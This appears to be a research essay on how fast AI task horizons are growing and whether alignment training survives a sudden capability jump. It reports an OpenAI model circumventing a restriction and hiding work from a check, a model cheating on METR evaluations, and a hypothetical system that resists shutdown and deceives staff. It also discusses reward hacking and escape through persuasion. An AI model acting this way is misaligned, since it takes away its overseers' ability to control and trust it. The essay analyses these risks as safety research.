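In March 2023, the best language model could complete tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes about half the time. By November 2026, the leading models could reportedly complete tasks that take about a working week. If the pace of the past two years continues, models should be able to complete tasks that take a working month within another year. Reaching that point in a few weeks would require much faster progress than any sustained pace researchers have measured.

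### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times its tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks, including most of the long ones, it uses an estimate instead. It also checks the AI agents' runs for cheating before counting their successes.

METR then fits a curve to the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

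*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is still one-hour work, because 1,000 copies of a model could divide the problems among themselves. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair may uncover problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

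### From 3.5 minutes to a working week

The last column of the table is a calculation from the models' release dates.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Time per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | about 170 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | about 50 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 140 days |
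| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 190 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 60 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | unknown |

The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 are estimates that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised steep curves. The mistake made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

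METR gives only a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. In November, it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that growth was still exponential for some abilities.

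The working-week figure comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information. The report said that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about that length and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The calculations below treat a working week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

### Which doubling time to use

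The published doubling times differ mainly because they cover different periods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results file after the March correction gives about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The correction therefore made little difference to the long-run trend.

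Some of the apparent acceleration to a doubling time of 89 days came from a change in METR's tasks. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The newer set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

Other estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. In January, one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reached the same figure, which it equated to roughly tenfold growth in a year. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and software were doubling every two to six months. The November figure of 3.6 months, measured with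 many new tasks, also fits. A doubling time of three and a half to four months is therefore better supported than 89 days.

### Whether successive models show jumps or a slope

The pace in the table is uneven. The horizon doubled in about 50 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, but doubling would have taken about 190 days at the pace between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Much of this variation could be noise, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes the 719 minutes it later estimated for Claude Opus 4.6.

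A few tasks can also make progress look like a leap. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can look up online, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. At the lower figure, the horizon would have doubled roughly every 170 days since Claude Opus 4.5, about the same rate as in the previous step.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these public tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a few AI research tasks in which the agent has to optimise something. On one task, training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

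Other releases looked like small steps. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and described it as an incremental improvement in line with the trend.

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not determine how far GPT-5.6 Sol had advanced, because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, so METR could easily have missed a real jump. METR concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the other leading models.

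The clearest recent case of an ability growing faster than its trend is reasoning without writing out the steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because the tests were almost too easy for Astra, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, is ahead of the forecast.

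This shows that a forecast fitted to several years of data can turn out to be wrong by years within a few months. It doesn't show that planning will jump in the same way. Agents on long projects can write down their reasoning, so they may gain little from being able to reason without writing.

The apparent trend can also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest one step up at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. When he includes Anthropic's internal models, he sees continuing acceleration.

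Overall, the horizon seems to have grown steadily, and faster since about 2024, though some of the underlying abilities have jumped. Without tests of the checkpoints between releases, we are still assuming that growth was smooth there too.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A horizon of 16 hours, the minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, since log<sub>2</sub>(167/16) is about 3.4. Under the simple formula for step accuracy, the error rate per step would have to fall to about a tenth of its current level.

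| Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 40 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 22 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 12 months | 7 months |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 months | 6 months |
| 54 days | 6 months | under 4 months |
| 17 days | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |

Going from 16 hours to a working month in six months would require a modest acceleration. The horizon would have to double every 54 days, which is about 1.6 times as fast as the trend since 2024 and a little over twice as fast as a doubling every four months. The fastest steps between models in the first table were about this fast, but developers would have to keep up that pace for half a year. Getting there in eight weeks would require a large acceleration, with the horizon doubling every 17 days, more than five times as fast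 as the trend since 2024.

If the leading models have already reached a working week, only about two doublings remain. At the 89-day pace, those would take about six months without any acceleration. Finishing in eight weeks would still require a doubling every 27 days, about four times as fast as the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November.

A working month is an arbitrary goal, and a higher one adds surprisingly little time. A project that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, is 3.6 doublings beyond that, which adds about 14 months if each doubling takes four months.

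### More from one training run, or from today's models

A single post-training run could cause a sudden acceleration, and it would need to improve the agent less than a tenfold rise in the horizon suggests. On METR's curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 would already complete about 20% of month-long (167-hour) tasks. Training would have to raise that rate to 50% for the horizon to reach 167 hours. A 20% success rate would give reinforcement learning plenty of successful attempts to learn from. But these figures require extrapolating the curve far beyond the data, because none of the tasks in METR's earlier set took more than 30 hours.

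Time is a bigger obstacle. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, one attempt at a month-long task takes about 33 hours, so eight weeks allow only about 40 consecutive attempts. Developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel, which makes each round of training more informative but doesn't add rounds. If each of the 1,000 training steps that Motwani and colleagues used had required a complete attempt at a month-long task, their training would have taken nearly four years.

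A fast run would therefore have to use shorter tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to longer ones. Kim and colleagues saw such transfer in Sudoku, but only over a modest range. The agent would also need a reliable reward, which is hard to provide for many of the decisions in a month-long project.

Developers could also get more out of the models they already have by giving them better tools, memory and instructions. This is the quickest change to make, but METR's comparisons suggest that ordinary software changes have limited effect. When METR ran five models with two sets of testing software, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes with one and 270 with the other. The largest proportional difference was for GPT-4o, at 9.2 minutes against 6.0, whereas moving from 16 hours to a working month requires a tenfold increase.

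METR compared two general-purpose setups, so a much better way of storing and using experience could still have a larger effect, as the overhang argument suggests.

### A new method

Byrnes gives the shortest estimates, but for a kind of AI that would replace language models. He thinks it could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in anywhere from almost no time to two years. At the low end, it would pass both points in a single training run, perhaps within the same week. He expects such a system to need so little computation that training it to the level of an adult human would take a couple of weeks.

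Byrnes's main argument is that slow, smooth progress requires an obstacle that researchers can remove only gradually. The obstacle must also let early versions do impressive work while keeping them well short of superintelligence. He can't think of one that fits the kind of AI he has in mind, but he accepts that language models face such obstacles because they depend on huge amounts of data and computation.

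A commenter who replied to Byrnes suggested computation as the missing obstacle and expected the first versions of any new method to work badly. The commenter gave only about a 3% chance that a small team with little hardware would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, and a roughly 10% chance to the broader possibility that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress would come before AI can fully automate AI research.

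The same commenter described how AI could cross the human range in months, or maybe weeks. At present, a tenfold increase in effective computation, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, seems to raise language models' ability by about one standard deviation of human ability. The commenter thought it plausible but unlikely that the same increase would add four to six standard deviations once AI reached human level.

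The commenter equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective computation, or tenfold about every nine months. Four standard deviations separate an average person from roughly the best in 30,000. AI would take about three years to cross that gap at the present rate, but six to nine months if each tenfold increase returned four to six standard deviations. Crossing it in weeks would require both that higher return and much faster research.

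### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster research is the only source of acceleration that now has direct evidence. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computation and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Shortly before, in its documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic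 had not released, so the difference doesn't mean progress sped up again in between.

The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR estimated that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computation does not explain it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the state of the art.

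Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, since a company doesn't advance 12 times as fast just because some of its employees work that much faster.

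Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the speed-up is real and Anthropic's index behaves the same way, progress 1.9 times as fast would cut the doubling time from 89 days to about 47. The horizon would then grow from 16 hours to a working month in about five months, and from a working week to a working month in a little over three. At the top of METR's range, with progress three times as fast, growing from a working week to a working month would take about nine weeks.

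But growth in the frontier's measured horizon hasn't sped up in this way. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, about the same as a year earlier. METR's horizons cover public models from several companies, while the Anthropic study included one company's internal models, so the acceleration may not have reached public frontier models yet. Or Anthropic's index, which relies on tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the gain. The 2027 models should help show which explanation is right.

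### What a feedback loop would look like

Even a powerful feedback loop takes time to build up. Suppose the first doubling takes 89 days and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A model would still need about 160 days to get from 16 hours to a working month, but only 17 more days to reach a working year.

This is a much stronger loop than anyone has measured, and in practice something would eventually slow it down. But it shows that a change lasting weeks can come at the end of a change lasting months. In this example, developers would see the doubling time fall from 89 days to 45 and then to 22 before the fastest part began.

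METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in months once AI agents automate AI research. For now, people are still involved in that research. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the company's models mainly as assistants, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In June, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

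AI research may still need people for their judgement. In METR's November tests, models were asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires the same sort of judgement, and the results of that choice can take months to appear. An AI that writes code much faster but can't choose good experiments would speed up only part of the research.

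METR found no major obstacle in methods, computation or data to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and said it had no confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz, who is much more worried, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, although he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle.

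### The case for several years

A 2023 essay on the future of language models argued that change would be slower. It said a model trained to imitate human writing should improve more slowly once it nears the level of the best human writing, so the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 shouldn't be extended far beyond human ability. Its writer expected companies to automate expert advice, management and software first. Research and the ability to form and carry out ambitious plans would take longer, because success in both is hard to measure. Several years of rapid economic change could therefore pass before anything more extreme happened.

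The argument about imitation doesn't rule out a fast rise to month-long projects, since people regularly complete them. It has also become somewhat weaker since developers began relying on reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for doing better than the people it learned from. The argument about measuring success has held up better, and METR's results on judgement support it. The essay also described how progress could become very fast. A model could spend extra time thinking, and developers could train its successor on the improved answers. The writer guessed that once this worked well, it might produce centuries of progress in how to think within a year.

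Naam's case for slow progress relies on newer evidence from inside AI companies. OpenAI published data in September and November 2026 on how often its models succeed at real internal tasks of different lengths, and Google released similar data for one period. Naam finds that the horizon for 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions, impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extrapolate METR's results using the capabilities index were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

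Growing from a 16-minute horizon to a working month would take more than nine doublings. That is over two years at 89 days per doubling, or about three years at four months per doubling. To get there in eight weeks, the horizon would have to double every six days. The 80% success rate used here is a stricter standard than the 50% in the earlier calculations, but that explains only part of the difference. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours on METR's 80% measure, which leaves between five and six doublings.

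Part of the remaining gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, while an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast. The same piece of work can therefore count as three hours in METR's tests and 20 minutes inside OpenAI. If this were the only difference, both horizons would double at the same rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the horizon on real work would trail the horizon on METR's tests by 15 to 20 months.

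Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the forecasts predicted. If that continues, models could complete month-long tasks in tests years before they can run real month-long projects. But this is only four months of data from one company, and staff may give models harder work as they improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

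## Would safety training survive a sudden jump?

A sudden gain in planning and execution would be much less dangerous if the training that keeps a model aligned still worked afterwards. Soares expects it to fail because he thinks capabilities generalise further than alignment. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse. Nobody has studied an AI system that has been through such a jump, so both sides rely on analogies, experiments with current models and a few incidents. In one of the most useful incidents, OpenAI had to suspend its own staff's access to a model it had built for very long tasks.

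### OpenMind passes its tests

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, which the staff take as a sign that they will accept being shut down. They learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so they seem to avoid unwanted side effects. They are as good at answering moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, as any other kind. The staff decide that alignment was easy after all.

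Then the general ability of one system rises sharply. Some of its training still works. For example, it had learned not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it keeps this habit because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere. But it no longer accepts being shut down, because it can achieve very little once switched off. It starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff when that helps.

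OpenMind's tests were sound for the situations they covered. If the system had passed 3,000 shutdown tests in a row, the staff could be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in 1,000 further tests of the same kind. But if none of the tests gave the system a chance to copy itself to another computer, the staff would have no idea what it would do if it got that chance. A jump in ability would give the system many more untested opportunities like this.

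Soares doesn't find a model's good answers to moral questions reassuring either. Chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but if both were made more intelligent, the chimpanzee wouldn't necessarily be more willing than the squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. Similarly, a model could understand exactly what people want and have no motive to provide it.

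He admits that this makes his view hard to test. He expects little new evidence before the jump, so people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance what those levels are.

### Mistakes in reasoning and mistakes in goals

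Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives the basic reason for the difference. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, and it can use those failures to correct the belief. It gets no similar feedback when its goal matches its developers' wishes only in the situations they tested.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates this with a model that has learned a false pattern because nearly all the logarithm answers in its training data start with a 2. Later the model uses a wrong logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. When the simulation goes wrong, the model traces the problem to the bad logarithm and, with no help from its developers, recalculates it without relying on the pattern.

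Suppose the training data sometimes rewarded flattery, and the model came to value both seeming kind and making people dependent on it. The model may well notice that it wants people to depend on it. But it can judge that desire only by the values it already has, and no failed simulation will show that the desire is wrong. It might give up flattery, give up kindness, or combine the two into something new.

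Soares thinks that better reasoning even works against some safety training, because staying switched on is useful for nearly everything a system might want.

The post from Goodfire adds that developers may choose the wrong goals even before any jump. A system that truly shared their values would sometimes tell its human raters things they didn't want to hear, and might spend time questioning whether its thousands of mathematics exercises were worth doing. It would score slightly lower than a system that cared only about its score, so training would favour the second system. The problem should get worse as developers move to long, open-ended tasks, because they will find it harder to predict which behaviour scores best.

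Human evolution is again the main real example. Whether or not it predicts a jump, it shows what can happen to goals when ability grows. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and in the ancestral environment hunger and sexual desire were enough to make them do so. When people came to understand reproduction, they didn't make passing on their genes their overriding goal, and they invented contraception. But they do try to correct inherited reactions that get in the way of what they want. For example, a pupil whose adrenaline rises in a mathematics test tries to calm down because she wants to do well.

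It isn't clear that evolution failed, though. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes summarises a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans have not died out and that most still want children. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can settle this, because evolution had no intentions. He asks instead whether Ev, his imaginary designer of humans, would be surprised by what people do now. She gave them a taste for sweet food in a world without ice cream, and now they eat ice cream. She made them curious so that they would explore their surroundings, and now they also explore video games.

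People created most of these new situations through their own inventions. An AI system that kept making discoveries would also keep creating situations that its training didn't cover.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

In 2023, Soares connected this argument to long-horizon tasks. Responding to people who thought language models had turned out not to want very much, he said that the models were also bad at long projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same.

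He uses "want" in a purely behavioral sense that does not require feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

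Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, such as a supplier that closes or a tool that stops working. A system that changed its goal after each setback would rarely finish anything. Soares therefore expects systems that get better at long projects to act more and more as if they want things. This follows almost directly from what execution means, and he calls the connection nearly tautological.

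The danger comes from his further claim that a system may steer towards a different outcome from the one its developers trained it to produce. He says he offers even less argument for this claim. If a system does this, developers who try to shut it down become another obstacle for it to get around.

Persistence alone would not make an agent try to get around its owner's rules. A shopkeeping agent's goal could be to make a profit within those rules and to stop when the owner asks. Greater persistence would then make it better at keeping the rules. The risk is that training teaches the agent to pursue profit and to see the rules as limits outside its goal. Developers may be unable to tell which of these goals an agent has while it is too weak to get past the limits.

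An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, a 2025 post, describes a hypothetical well-behaved agent called SuperClaude that is sorting product reviews. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was sorting them, remembers that the user wanted to know how good the product was, and reports back. The same useful habit could lead it to ask why it does what users want at all.

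The model might conclude that it wants to be helpful and honest, as its developers intended, or that preventing harm is most important and it should force people to be safe. While working this out, it could imagine being in charge of the world, a situation its training probably never covered. According to the post, reinforcement learning on long tasks would probably give only limited protection, since it teaches an agent to stick for a while to whatever goal it has received.

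The post's writer is uncertain about all of this. A kind agent may well settle on kind goals, and monitoring its written reasoning might catch a bad conclusion early. As of September 2025, the writer had found no experiments that directly studied how reasoning about goals changes them.

### Judging an outcome is easier than producing it

Millidge started from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that the part of the system that judges answers usually generalises better than the part that produces them. The judging part, called a reward model, scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Millidge observes that developers often make a reward model by adding a small, simple component to a large language model, and that this works well without much effort. He takes this as evidence that judging answers is easier than producing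 them.

He thinks it is easier partly because people talk about their values all the time. A language model learns those values from its pretraining text, along with everything else about the world. Learning to act coherently for a long time in a complicated world is much harder, as the struggles of AI agents show.

Mathematics offers a more general reason to expect the same thing, since checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. In everyday life, people can easily tell that a situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about. Millidge thinks human problems mostly come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and seldom from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. Young children also know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

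Finally, a system can handle doubt about values by being cautious. If it isn't sure whether an outcome would be good, it can assume the outcome would be bad and leave things alone. It would miss some opportunities but generally avoid disasters. Doubt about how the world works is harder to handle, because a system that wants a particular result has to explore and act despite its uncertainty.

These arguments are strong evidence that capable systems will understand human values, but Soares already accepts that such systems will get better at answering moral questions. He doubts that this understanding will control what they do, and Millidge's evidence is weaker on that point. Millidge says he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly by planning and partly by learned habit.

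He also accepts that a powerful model might find and exploit mistakes in the reward model. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is harmful but scores higher than any good plan. An agent that considers only one plan has a 0.1% chance of choosing a harmful one, while an agent that considers 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score has about a 63% chance. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, so better planning has made the system less safe. Caution would help only if the reward model assigned high uncertainty to those harmful plans.

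### How closely people supervise the system

Byrnes thinks both sides are right about different kinds of AI. People can have clear preferences about things that nobody knows how to do. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is against making one. If an AI system has really taken on such preferences, they can guide it well beyond its present abilities, and it can ask people when it isn't sure.

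This works best while people stay closely involved. When the system and its users discover something that creates new options, the users can say what they think of those options before the system goes further. Byrnes notes that people mostly use language models this way today, which may be one reason Millidge's view seems to fit them.

Soares's argument applies better to a system that learns on its own and goes through many rounds of discovery between checks. Each round could change the system's options and how it understands its goals. After enough rounds, it would face choices that its developers never considered and gave it no preferences about.

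Byrnes expects companies to build such systems eventually, because many jobs require them. An AI chief executive, for example, would have to keep figuring out new things in new fields, and no advance test could cover them all. He is unsure whether a system could be creative in its work without also finding creative ways to satisfy its own drives. He leans towards pessimism, even though developers, unlike Ev, can examine a model's internal workings and supervise it as it runs.

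A commenter on his essay was more hopeful, because models have improved fairly gradually. If each new model were only 10% more capable than the last, methods that worked on one should mostly work on the next. A tenfold gain would take about 24 such steps, and developers could find and fix problems after each one. Byrnes replied that today's models have not yet begun the change that worries him, so their good behavior can't show what will happen during it. But the commenter's argument explains why a sudden jump would be worse than a gradual one, since developers would face all the new problems at once.

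### What carries over in current models

Alignment training can affect behavior well outside the situations it covers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model also improved on 44 tests it had not trained on, which differed in subject, task and scoring method. The tests covered deception, honesty, flattery and reward hacking (getting a reward through an unintended shortcut). Even when OpenAI limited the training to health, the model behaved better in other fields.

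Another method, alignment midtraining, did not carry over as well. Between pretraining and post-training, developers train a model on documents meant to make it more aligned. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the method worked on tests close to the training documents. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, however, a model trained on documents about aligned behavior scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned behavior.

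*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reported better results from training models on documents that discuss a model's specification, the developer's written account of how the model should behave. Two models given the same alignment training afterward could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced harmful behavior by agents.

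This supports part of each side's case. The examples in the later training fitted more than one set of values, much as Soares would expect. But the developers used ordinary documents to influence which set the model adopted.

These experiments moved a model to new subjects or settings while its abilities stayed roughly the same, so none of them tested a large rise in capability. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that a model must behave well for the right reasons if people are to trust it when they can't check its work. According to the post, current models haven't faced that situation because people can still review what they do. Reviewers may want another model's help with a very long transcript, but they can still understand the actions in it.

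### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to the model and monitored its behavior.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the area OpenAI had confined it to. Once, it spent an hour getting past a restriction so that it could publish a result, following the test's public rules, which called for publication, instead of its instructions to report only inside the company. Another time, it disguised part of its work from an automatic check, while openly telling the user what it was doing and why.

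OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behavior. Short tests can miss it because they give a model little time to go wrong. Suppose a model does something seriously unwanted once in every 1,000 hours of work. Running 200 six-minute tests takes 20 hours in total, so there is a 98% chance that they find nothing. If staff then give the model 200 jobs that take 40 hours each, they should expect about eight incidents.

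More short tests would not have solved the whole problem. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which a six-minute test can't reveal. Many of OpenAI's controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking actions that together led to something nobody would have approved.

The episode therefore supports the worry about relying on short tests. It also fits Soares's argument about wanting, because the persistence that helped the model with hard problems also helped it get around restrictions. But forgetting an instruction is a failure of execution rather than a hidden goal. Better execution could make it less common, so in cases like this, a gain in capability would improve alignment.

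OpenAI's fix supports the more hopeful view. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions for longer, which kept it aligned through longer runs. It also added a monitor that follows the model's work throughout a session and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

OpenAI then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The test was imperfect because the model didn't always attempt the same actions again in a replay. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is good evidence that developers can learn from such failures, but it comes from the company's own account of a short period, and more serious incidents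 involving OpenAI's agents came to light later in the year.

The episode was not a sharp left turn. OpenAI had deliberately built a model for long tasks and did not report a sudden rise in general capability. In the examples OpenAI gave, the model was trying to complete the tasks it had received, though by unacceptable means. Most importantly, people noticed the problem in time to stop the model, retrain it and try again, whereas the third claim in the threat model of Krakovna and her co-authors is that people can't intervene in time.

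### When a jump would be most dangerous

OpenAI could try different repairs because the model could not prevent them. Adam Jermyn, an alignment researcher, has compared what would happen if the first sharp left turn occurred in a weak system, a roughly human-level one or a far stronger one.

A sharp left turn in a weak system would do little damage. Researchers could watch a system that had looked aligned become misaligned, find out why, and test remedies on the next one. They could repeat this several times and develop a science of such failures before anything very dangerous existed.

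If a sharp left turn came only in a system far more capable than humans, researchers could first use aligned systems with superhuman abilities to solve what might be much of the alignment problem.

Jermyn considers a sharp left turn near human level the most dangerous. The system could already do great harm, but researchers would have no experience with less severe failures and no help from superhuman assistants. They might have to solve the problem on their first attempt.

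Jermyn points out that a system could do enormous harm without making scientific discoveries, just by planning well and using public information. Long-horizon ability could therefore make a system dangerous before it can contribute much to alignment research.

Byrnes gives another reason not to count on help from stronger systems. He accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers 50% more productive. But he thinks a system that could replace them, or multiply their output by ten, would need the autonomous learning he identifies with the sharp left turn. If so, researchers would have to solve the problem before they could get the help. Jermyn's hopeful case could still hold if less autonomous systems can do enough of the work.

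The OpenAI episode most resembles Jermyn's weak case, since researchers saw the failures while they could still correct them. However, a weak system might not show every failure that a stronger one would. For instance, if it can't plan a deception that lasts for weeks, researchers can't study how it would carry one out.

Jermyn suggested putting weak models in situations that encourage alignment failures, so that researchers meet the problem earlier. A commenter on his post wanted to go further and study human-level systems inside simulations, where they would not know about laboratories or the internet and so would not know there was anything to escape from. Jermyn expected developers to train their systems on huge amounts of ordinary text instead, which would teach them about both. His best guess was that such a system would get out by persuading someone in the laboratory to give it internet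 access, though OpenAI's model got past its restriction without persuading anyone.

A real system may not fit any of the three cases neatly, because its abilities can develop unevenly. By late 2026, AI systems could apparently solve famous mathematical problems but still designed poor evaluations of other AI systems. A jump in planning now could therefore produce a system that is far beyond human level in mathematics and dangerous in practical matters, but not yet much help with alignment research.

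## Is a smooth transition of weeks or months any safer?

A smooth transition is safer than a jump if people can learn from the weaker systems before the stronger ones arrive. That depends on how quickly they notice a problem, understand it and fix it. In 2026, leading AI companies took from a week to seven months to notice serious incidents involving their own models. At that pace, people would have a lot of time to fix problems in a two-year transition but very little in an eight-week one.

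### What people could learn from weaker systems

Christiano expects gradual progress, with very powerful AI arriving before incredibly powerful AI. People would then have lived with weaker systems for years before they met the most dangerous ones. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he would call a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate. Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

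Christiano's test covers years of change across the whole economy, so a transition could pass it and still include an eight-week rise in one ability, such as running long projects. He has also written that AI could go within months from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable, and that this would make alignment harder.

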